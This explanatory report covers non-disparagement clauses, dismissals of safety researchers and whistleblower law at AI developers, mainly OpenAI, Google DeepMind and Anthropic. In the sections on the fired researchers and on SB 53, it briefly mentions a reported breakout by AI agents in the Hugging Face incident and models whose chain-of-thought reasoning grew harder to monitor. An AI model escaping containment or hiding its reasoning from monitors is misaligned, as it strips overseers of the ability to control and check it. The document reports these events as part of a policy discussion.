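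OpenAI promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers. The promise did not rule out such a clause in an individually negotiated agreement, for example in return for extra severance pay. That arrangement would differ from the 2024 papers because the employee could refuse the extra money and keep everything already earned.

Former staff can still have much of their wealth tied up in the company. In July 2026 Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just founded his own company, told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up vested equity was a "huge proportion of my net worth" and that he was stressed about what would happen to it. Someone in his position may hesitate to criticise OpenAI even if no contract forbids it, though his comments are no evidence that OpenAI limits what he may say.

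## What limits on speech have other AI developers used?

OpenAI put its lifelong ban on criticism in the papers people signed when they left, so an employee could refuse to sign, as Kokotajlo did. Google DeepMind put a similar ban in agreements that some of its British staff accepted as part of their jobs, so they were already bound by it when they resigned. Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses, mostly in severance agreements, and began removing them in June 2024.

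### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, resigned in October 2026 over Google's military work. On 21 October he posted on X a clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, he wrote that the clause "forbids any criticism forever" and makes no exception for protected disclosures. He also said that he had raised the problem in a formal protected disclosure in September and that nothing had changed.

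On the same day, the BBC published an interview with Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had just resigned from DeepMind after three years. She criticised Google, although she told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her from doing so "for the duration of my life", IBTimes UK reports.

Neither of them left over safety testing. In April, Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified settings for "any lawful government purpose". IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reports that the contract restricts domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no veto over particular uses and little visibility into them. Liguori also objected to Project Nimbus, a cloud contract that Google and Amazon hold with the Israeli government. A future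 AI turning on humanity was not her main worry. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* reports her view that attention to "rogue" models lets company leaders avoid responsibility for what they are deciding now.

A ban on all criticism covers both a complaint about a Pentagon contract and a complaint about a rushed safety test. Kirsch linked the two subjects in a statement on X, saying that staff were "scared to speak out about AI safety and its uses in warfare" because of their employment contracts (Paul, 2026, *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*).

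Liguori's interview prompted current staff in Britain to read their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens of people joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some openly criticised the clause and others posted an emoji reading "1984", after George Orwell's novel. Two employees spoke anonymously to the Washington Post, which reviewed a contract and published its report on 3 November. The ban in that contract had no end date and still applied after the employee left, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish account of the Post's report.

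These two employees based their argument on the general risks of AI. One said that the technology was changing very fast, that the public deserved to know about its harms, and that "often this is the only way that people find out", as quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) notes that the number of people bound by the clause is not public.

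### Google's answer

On 30 October, before the Post's article appeared, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google also told reporters that month that it had strict policies against retaliation. On 3 November a spokesperson said Google had recently updated its terms for new hires, "which included removing the post-termination aspect of non-disparagement clauses". Google added that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and that staff could raise concerns with senior leaders through internal channels.

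IBTimes UK points out that the new terms do not apply to contracts staff have already signed. Google did not say whether it would amend those contracts. The change lets new hires criticize Google after they leave, but they apparently still may not disparage it while they work there.

For example, an engineer who signed the old terms in 2024 and now thinks Google tested a model too hastily would not be allowed to say so publicly while she works at DeepMind. The executive's promise would not help her, because it concerned people who leave. If she resigned, the ban would still be in her contract, but Google has said it will not enforce it. A colleague who joined last month would have no such ban after leaving, though he would probably know much less about how the company tests its models. A duty of confidentiality would presumably still bind them both.

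The staff who spoke to the Post want Google to remove the clause from existing contracts so that their legal position is clear. British law already voids such a clause insofar as it would prevent a protected disclosure, but much ordinary criticism is not protected.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic faced similar questions in 2024, when a LessWrong user called habryka raised the subject of its non-disparagement agreements. Neel Nanda, a former employee, confirmed under his own name that he had signed one. He wrote in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had worked at Anthropic for six months, left in mid-2022 and received a cash payment as part of his separation agreement. He called the non-disparagement term "concealed". The agreement also included a non-disclosure term.

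Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the forum for the company. He said Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity, so nobody had risked losing equity by criticising it, but it had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. The company had since recognised that this routine use "conflicts with our mission", and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed an agreement with these terms was free to say so.

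McCandlish went a little further in a second reply, included in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*. He wrote that Anthropic was not claiming that it had "never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement", but that anyone who had signed one could now say so, whatever the agreement said about secrecy. Anthropic would continue to honour its own obligations, for example under mutual agreements. habryka complained that this still did not answer his question, and asked him to confirm that the company had asked at least some employees to sign confidential agreements. According to Nanda's account, it had asked at least one.

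Anthropic's terms put much less financial pressure on departing employees than OpenAI's did. Nanda had no equity to lose, and he would have given up only the new payment by refusing to sign. He wrote that there was "nothing shady going on" with threats to earlier pay. But he also wrote that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and had not seriously considered leaving without signing. Someone offered money at the end of a job can agree not to criticize the company when they have no criticism in mind, but may want to criticize it years later.

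Keeping the agreement secret caused a separate harm, as it had at OpenAI, because outsiders could misread a former employee's silence. Letting people disclose the agreement fixes that, but does not by itself let them explain what they think went wrong.

After the discussion began, Nanda asked Anthropic to release him, and it released him from both the non-disparagement and non-disclosure terms. McCandlish told others with concerns to email the company's human resources department. Former employees who worry about the company's reaction may not want to identify themselves as likely critics by emailing. OpenAI reduced this problem by writing to its former staff itself.

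In 2024, McCandlish described the removal of the terms from standard agreements as work in progress. His statement does not rule out a non-disparagement clause in an individually negotiated agreement.

### What an unenforced clause still does

Google's position implies that a clause it will not use against former staff does them no harm, and there is some evidence for this. In April 2026 Kirsch said publicly that he was "incredibly ashamed" of the Pentagon deal, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). He had already signed the 2024 agreement, and he did not resign from Google until October. In February Liguori helped organise a demonstration outside DeepMind's office, with banners such as "No AI in the kill chain". Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind, left in June and criticised senior management in a blog post the next month, according to Financial Express'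 *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. His contract may not have contained the clause, however.

But this list of critics includes only people who spoke, so it cannot show that the clause deterred nobody. One of the Post's sources doubted that Google could enforce the ban and said, "If it's not enforceable then the reason is to basically intimidate people." The source was guessing at Google's motive. A company can also keep an old clause out of habit, because it reuses last year's contract for new recruits.

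The protest suggests that the clause had a limited effect before October. Some staff found it only after Liguori's interview prompted them to look, so it cannot have kept them quiet before then. The clause is also not among the demands that Paul lists from the staff who sought union recognition in May. Those demands included an independent ethics body and a right to refuse work on moral grounds. Liguori described a broader fear that deleting the clause would not remove. "You feel you are being watched, you can't speak," she told the BBC, adding that people worried about their careers. In May another DeepMind engineer had brought a legal claim that Google dismissed him unfairly after he protested against its work for Israel, as Booth (2026) reported in *AI engineer says Google unfairly sacked him after he protested*.

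The clause may matter more now that staff know about it. A person who warns the public takes the legal risk alone, while nearly all the benefit goes to other people, so even a small risk may be enough to stop her. Google's promise lowers the risk, but she would need a lawyer to tell her whether a later executive could withdraw it and whether it would still hold if she criticised Google from a job at a competitor. As Spider's Web puts it, an employer promising not to apply a term is not the same as removing the term from a signed contract.

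Google would lose little by striking the clause. It can already sue over false statements that damage its reputation, and its confidentiality agreements protect its secrets. The clause mainly adds power over true criticism and honest opinion, which Google says it does not intend to use against people who have left. OpenAI showed in 2024 that a developer can release many former staff from such promises at once.

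The case for some restraint is stronger while a person still works for the company. An employer can reasonably expect people not to campaign against its products while it pays them, and public criticism can damage the trust among colleagues that Joshua Achiam wanted to protect. Spider's Web points out that criticising an employer does not make an employee impartial, and that the employee may misjudge a risk, lack the business context or disagree with a lawful decision. It concludes that companies should not silence staff completely, but that not every internal dispute should become a public leak. Google should answer mistaken criticism in public rather than forbid criticism for life, because a ban also stops accurate warnings.

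### Long notice periods and rules on publishing

Some contract terms can discourage speech without mentioning it. In March 2025 Nando de Freitas, a Microsoft vice-president and former DeepMind researcher, wrote on X that DeepMind staff contacted him every week "in despair" about their notice periods and noncompetes. A noncompete is a promise not to work for a rival for a set time after leaving. Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing* (2025), citing Business Insider, reports that these terms could in some cases keep a developer out of work for up to a year while Google paid them. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that the terms especially affected people who worked on key projects.

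Google replied that its contracts met market standards and that, given the sensitive nature of the work, it used noncompetes "selectively to protect our legitimate interests". De Freitas worked for a competitor, so he also had an interest in the matter. However, he asked DeepMind staff to speak to current DeepMind leaders and not to contact him. His complaint was about careers, and he did not accuse Google of using the terms to prevent criticism.

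Long notice periods and noncompetes could still limit what staff say. An employee serving a long notice period is still employed, so a ban on criticism during employment would presumably still bind her. This weakens the concession Google made to new hires, because they would be free to criticise only after the notice ended. Someone Google is paying during a noncompete also has an income to protect and cannot yet take a job with a rival.

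The delay matters because developers replace AI models quickly. OpenAI released o3 only 11 months after GPT-4o. A researcher who waited a year to describe a rushed test would probably be talking about a model the company had already replaced, and her warning would come too late for most of the people who had used it.

A company can also control what its researchers publish, even without a non-disparagement clause. In November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a Google manager, demanded that Timnit Gebru, who helped to lead the company's research on AI ethics, retract a paper. The paper, which Gebru had written with colleagues, criticised a type of AI that powered some of Google's search results, according to Fortune's *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted* (2021). Gebru left Google the following month, and she and the company disagreed about whether it had fired her or accepted her resignation.

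Companies have ordinary reasons to review papers before publication, such as catching mistakes and protecting trade secrets. But the same review lets a manager object to a conclusion that embarrasses the company, and outsiders rarely learn of papers that are never published. The demand to Gebru became public as part of a much larger dispute over her departure. Google made that demand six years ago, and it does not show what the company's publication rules are today.

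### The terms compared

The last column gives the latest reported position, which for some terms is several years old.

| Company | Type of clause | When it binds | What enforces it | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, some existing UK contracts | Non-disparagement | During employment and for life afterwards | Google could in principle act on a breach of contract | Still in the contracts in early November 2026; Google says it will not enforce the clause against leavers |
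| Google DeepMind, new hires | Non-disparagement | During employment | The employer's power over its staff | Google announced in November 2026 that it had removed the ban after employment |
| Google DeepMind | Long notice periods and noncompetes | For up to a year in some cases | The contract, with pay during the wait | In selective use in 2025, according to Google |
| Google | Control over research papers | Before publication, or through a demand to retract | Managers' authority | Documented in a case from 2020 |
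| Anthropic, severance agreements | Non-disparagement, in some cases confidential | After leaving | The agreement, which Nanda signed in return for cash | In 2024 Anthropic was removing the terms from standard agreements and said signers could disclose them |
| Anthropic, some contracts outside the US | Non-disparagement | Not stated | The employment contract | In 2024 Anthropic was removing the terms from standard agreements |

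## Have employees been punished for raising safety concerns?

OpenAI has dismissed at least five people who had raised concerns about safety or security: Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, a senior safety executive in January 2026, and Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around 1 October 2026. The company says it dismissed all of them for other reasons. Too little evidence is public to settle any of these disputes. Many other employees of AI companies have criticised their employers openly and kept their jobs.

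### Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024

After an internal investigation, OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner worked on the company's Superalignment team, and Izmailov had moved from that team to work on reasoning models. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was not clear what the two had allegedly leaked.

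In a June 2024 podcast, which thezvi discusses in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said that he had sent the board a memo about OpenAI's security, that human resources had given him a warning, and that the company had asked about his loyalty. As for the leak, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times in July that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

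Aschenbrenner agrees that he shared a document with people outside OpenAI but disputes that it was sensitive. The public cannot judge whether it was without reading it, and does not know whether OpenAI would have dismissed a colleague who had shared the same document but had never complained to the board.

Even if the leak was an excuse, the real reason may have been office politics. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who reportedly played a key role in the attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* pointed out that Aschenbrenner apparently did not sign the letter demanding Altman's return, which about 95% of the staff signed.

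### The executive who opposed an adult-content product

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a planned adult-content product and raised concerns about child safety. The company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the case to argue for a new law, because almost nobody could prove that such a dismissal was retaliation.

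Her objections and her dismissal soon afterwards are on record, but the discrimination complaint and the company's findings are not public. The timing could point to retaliation, but someone can also make a genuine complaint against a manager just after she has criticised a product. OpenAI has a better reason for secrecy here than in the other two disputes, because publishing the file could identify the man who says she discriminated against him.

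### What Balesni, Korbak and Wang worked on

The three researchers dismissed in October 2026 were well known for work on monitoring the reasoning of AI models. A reasoning model writes out its intermediate steps in a text called a chain of thought, which people or programs can read to check whether the model is planning something harmful. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve this ability, which specialists call monitorability. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

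At OpenAI, Korbak investigated why the chains of thought of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Balesni studied how models come to pursue aims their developers did not intend. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni had earlier been a founding member of Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, both outside evaluators.

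In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies discussed new designs that could let models reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research non-profit, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. The Wall Street Journal reported what followed in an article that Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an internal channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he then sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets.

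Balesni and Korbak also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had agreed to let METR examine the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry, and METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the agents' logs.

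Greenblatt was thus both campaigning against designs that OpenAI might use and helping with an inquiry that OpenAI had approved. Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt both on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Someone who knew only that the two were in contact could not tell whether a message concerned the campaign or the inquiry.

### The search for a leak

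On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the article "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak, and its security team questioned several people, including Balesni, Korbak and Wang.

The security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected that the leak had come from Greenblatt and wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages to him. Some of the researchers had set these messages to delete automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

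All three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Korbak told the Journal that disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The dispute is harder to settle because the messages were deleted, so neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to prove whether there was a leak. OpenAI also had reason to worry about its secrets. The Free Press Journal reports that police had recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at the company.

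### What OpenAI told each of them

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. The company gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote on X, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings about monitorability. He later told the Journal that OpenAI had accused him of using "unsanctioned channels", which suggests that it objected at least partly to his use of Signal.

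Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report carried by KJZZ.

Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. The company had given her this access for recruiting, and she says she asked it to remove the access nearly a year earlier, but it did not. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake. She says she reported the mistake immediately and did not share the message's contents. OpenAI's spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. If so, OpenAI must have objected to something else, but it has not said what.

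The company's public statements are firm but general. On 9 October it wrote that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a "pattern of misconduct" but did not link it to the Hugging Face incident or to contact with METR. That is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard in the meeting.

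OpenAI has not said publicly which information the three mishandled, who received it, which rules they broke, whether it had warned any of them before, or who gave The Information its story. Concern for their privacy could explain withholding these details from the public, but not from the researchers themselves. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns. thezvi noted that OpenAI spoke of a breach of trust that the researchers had not mentioned, without saying whether it had told them about it.

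### The open letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October, the three published their four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the Safety Advisory Group. They wrote that they had acted within "the working norms of the time", and that staff could no longer tell where the limits were. They also said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

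The letter makes three recommendations:

- OpenAI must keep its public promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and must not use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw.
- It must preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models.
- It must continue to support open discussion between its own safety researchers and those elsewhere.

The researchers also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

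OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations. It gave reporters part of a memo that an unnamed research leader had sent to staff on 7 October, the day before the researchers published their letter. The leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. thezvi welcomed this but pointed out that OpenAI would have said the same even if it disagreed, since no company would announce that it opposed open discussion. He argued that only actions that required some sacrifice from the company could reassure its staff.

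Since then OpenAI has partly acted on the first recommendation, through its November agreements with four outside evaluators. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worries that employees will be too afraid to tell such auditors what is really happening. A written rule on what staff may share would help. When Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's, it told its staff to share information with them except in certain categories, such as the architecture of its models. An Anthropic engineer at least knows from this rule that she may discuss a failed safety test with METR but not the failed model's design.

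### Inquiries since October

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said on the day the news broke, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats, including Casar, sent Altman 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered this grounds for dismissal, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

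These are the right questions, but Casar had taken a side before the researchers gave their account, and a letter from individual members of Congress cannot compel an answer. The lawmakers asked OpenAI to reply by 13 November, but no reply appears to be public. They also complained about an omission in OpenAI's 31 August answer to an earlier letter from Casar, which did not mention the two employees who had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack.

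The three researchers do not appear to have sued OpenAI. California sued the company on 16 November over its alleged failure to contain experimental AI systems, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. OpenAI disputes the allegations. If the case leads to the release of internal messages about the Hugging Face investigation, some may show how managers viewed Korbak's and Balesni's work with METR.

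### How to tell a pretext from a real breach

In cases like these, it is hard to judge whether the employer's stated reason is a pretext that hides the real one, partly because the same job can lead an employee both to criticise the company and to break its rules. A researcher who works with outside auditors every day learns a lot about the company's weaknesses, and has many more chances to disclose more than the rules allow than a colleague who never speaks to outsiders. OpenAI could therefore dismiss several prominent critics for real breaches without intending to punish criticism.

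An employer can also have mixed motives for dismissing someone. Suppose an engineer breaks a rule by sending an auditor an internal document. Her manager would normally give her a warning, but he dismisses her because he is tired of her complaints. The company can truthfully say that she broke the rule, even though she would have kept her job if she had not complained.

A third possibility is that OpenAI made an honest mistake. Balesni said part of him hoped the cause was "just a badly executed investigation", made worse by paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer. If so, OpenAI would have treated the three unfairly without meaning to punish them for their views, though their colleagues might be just as frightened.

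Several kinds of evidence would help to separate these explanations.

| Evidence | Points to a pretext | Points to a real breach | What is public about October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | OpenAI introduced or tightened it afterwards | A clear written rule already covered the conduct | OpenAI calls its policies clear; the researchers say the norms shifted |
| The information | It was harmless, or OpenAI had approved sharing it | A specific secret reached someone with no right to it | OpenAI has not identified any secret |
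| Treatment of colleagues | Others did the same and kept their jobs | OpenAI dismissed everyone who did the same | The security team questioned other people, but the outcome is unknown |
| The stated reason | It is vague or changes | It is specific and stays the same | Korbak says he received nothing in writing |
| The trigger | The investigation followed criticism and nothing else | A separate event prompted it | A news article prompted it, after months of internal criticism |
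| The penalty | It was harsher than usual | It was the usual one | Unknown |

In OpenAI's favour, The Information's article gave the company an ordinary reason to look for a leak, whatever it thought of the three researchers. Its vague explanations favour the researchers, although lawyers often advise employers to say as little as possible. thezvi suggests that OpenAI may also have learned from 2024, when it told Aschenbrenner exactly why it was dismissing him and came out looking worse.

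The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated any other employees who used disappearing messages with METR's contractors. If any of them still work there, the case for a pretext becomes much stronger. An independent person could check this in the company's files without publishing secrets or personal details.

Some former employees think the pattern is enough evidence of retaliation. Girish Sastry, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that the company "throws around vague explanations" and waits for people to forget. The pattern makes retaliation more plausible only if the earlier cases were retaliation too, and Aschenbrenner's case and the executive's are also unresolved.

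### Critics who kept their jobs

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that asked for AI development to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Few employees would risk such criticism in public if AI companies routinely punished it. Wang, who had coined the term "pacing", later put the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at the leading developers. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI.

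OpenAI evidently did not dismiss people simply for signing the letter, or it would have lost hundreds of staff. But signing was a fairly safe way to speak, because the letter asked governments to act, did not accuse a particular company of rushing a test, and had many signatories. In September Altman and Amodei also endorsed pacing, so any of their staff who called for it after that were agreeing with their own chief executive.

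While still at OpenAI, Balesni wrote on X that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. OpenAI later dismissed both. Their posts show that the company tolerated harsh opinions for a time, and the dismissals do not prove that it stopped. But colleagues who remember Korbak's post may now be less sure that they are allowed to write something similar.

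All of this happened before October, so it cannot show how the dismissals affected those who stayed. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns, but he has an interest in the matter and the colleagues are anonymous. thezvi noticed that nobody at OpenAI was commenting publicly on the dismissals, though staff who did not know the facts would have had good reason to stay quiet even if they were not afraid. In November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic still criticised the companies to Axios, but anonymously.

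### Resigning in public

Other employees spoke out after resigning. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left in September 2026. He warned that some of the people building AI saw a real chance that it would kill everyone, and his warning spread widely. He told the Journal that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shocked him. NDTV reported that month that he left before his equity had vested. Employees who resign normally lose unvested equity whatever their reason for leaving, so he gave up money he would have earned by staying. Under OpenAI's 2024 exit papers, by contrast, departing employees risked losing equity that had already vested.

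David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety employee, said in early October that the time for trial and error was over. According to Tuoi Tre News, he had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. In an article for the Atlantic, he criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. He wanted precautions closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

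Robinson gave up a job in which he could directly influence those safety reports, though how much money he lost is not public. Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, who left Google DeepMind in October over its military work, also took a legal risk, because their contracts barred them for life from criticising Google.

None of the four says that the company forced them out, so their resignations are not evidence of retaliation, but they show how much some people will give up to speak freely. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks the sacrifice can be worthwhile. He argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that public objections by staff have a "pretty remarkable" record of changing what companies do, partly because companies fear losing the people they need. Altman and Amodei endorsed pacing within days of Coxon's resignation, which fits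 Wiblin's argument, but they were also responding to a summer of security failures and to a letter that more than a thousand industry employees had signed.

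## Which laws protect an employee who warns about AI risks?

An employee who thinks her company rushed a safety test may have no illegal act to report. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, and few laws specify how long developers must test a model. OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's tests into one week in 2024, and nobody has shown that this was illegal. If the company had dismissed an employee for complaining about that schedule, she might have had no legal claim even if she was right about the danger.

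In the United States the gap exists partly because Congress has protected whistleblowers one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* traces these protections from nuclear energy in 1978 to the federal government in 1989 and later the airlines. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the 1989 law protects warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" even when the danger breaks no law, but it covers only government employees. In the case of the attack on Hugging Face, they say it is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the breakout and warned a government agency.

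A law can protect an employee who warns about AI risks by punishing an employer that retaliates, or by voiding a contract term that forbids the warning. An employee bound by a broad confidentiality agreement needs both protections, because a company that cannot dismiss her might still sue her.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, which in practice means the largest AI companies. Its whistleblower provisions cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. A biologist who tests models for weapons risks qualifies, but a product engineer who hears that managers cut those tests short probably does not, and neither does a contractor.

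These employees can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, but only if it results from a "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that encouraged hundreds of people to harm themselves, one at a time, would not meet this definition because no single incident would be large enough.

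Covered employees can also report a breach of SB 53 itself, without having to show that a catastrophe is possible. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company promised four weeks of testing in its framework and managers allowed four days, an evaluator could report the broken promise. OpenAI's 2025 framework does not commit the company to any particular length of testing, so its staff would find this route harder to use. Awkwardly, a company that makes precise promises gives its employees more to report than one with a vague framework.

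The employee can report the problem to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct it. The list of recipients does not include journalists. Developers may not adopt or enforce any contract that prevents these reports.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, leaving out anyone the report accuses. This channel partly meets the demand for anonymous reporting in the 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn*. However, anonymity is hard to preserve in a small team. If only four people knew that a test stopped early, their managers can guess which of them reported it.

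An employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court to stop it while the case continues, and can recover her lawyers' fees if she wins. She has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. That rule would help the employee in a dispute like those over OpenAI's dismissals, because most of the evidence is in the employer's files.

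California's general whistleblower statute covers employees outside the safety teams, but only when they reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of a law or regulation. One advantage over SB 53 is that, under a later amendment (SB 497), courts presume retaliation if the employer punishes an employee within 90 days of such a report, unless the employer can show otherwise.

Congress could change these protections. The FRONTIER Act, a bill on severe AI risks introduced in July 2026, would move frontier safety rules in California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If a federal law completely replaced SB 53, it could also remove that law's protection for staff, unless Congress wrote an equivalent. Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the bill's two authors, has since been reworking it to override only state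 laws that are less strict, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Securities law

SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from hindering a person who wants to communicate directly with Securities and Exchange Commission staff about a possible violation of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to prevent such communication, or threatening to do so, breaks the rule. The 2024 whistleblower complaint about OpenAI's contracts concerned this rule.

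The rule's great strength is that the SEC can enforce it before any employee has spoken up. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the SEC can act against a contract whether or not it stopped a particular employee from reporting. The rule also covers companies that aren't publicly traded. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements let former staff file complaints but required them to give up any reward. OpenAI's 2024 exit form may have done the same.

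The difficulty for an AI evaluator is that a short test is a matter for the SEC only if the company may have deceived investors, for example by telling them that it had tested a model for a month. The rule itself gives her no compensation, but the Dodd-Frank Act offers reinstatement and double back pay. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank protects only people who have reported to the SEC, so an evaluator who tells only her manager gets nothing from it.

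The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers reports to a manager. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that it may protect staff of listed companies who disclose shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so its employees gained this protection only recently. The law also covers people who work for a listed company's contractors, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. FMR* in 2014. A contractor could therefore have a claim for reporting that Anthropic had misdescribed its testing to shareholders, but not for reporting only that the tests seemed too short.

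### US labour law and non-disparagement clauses

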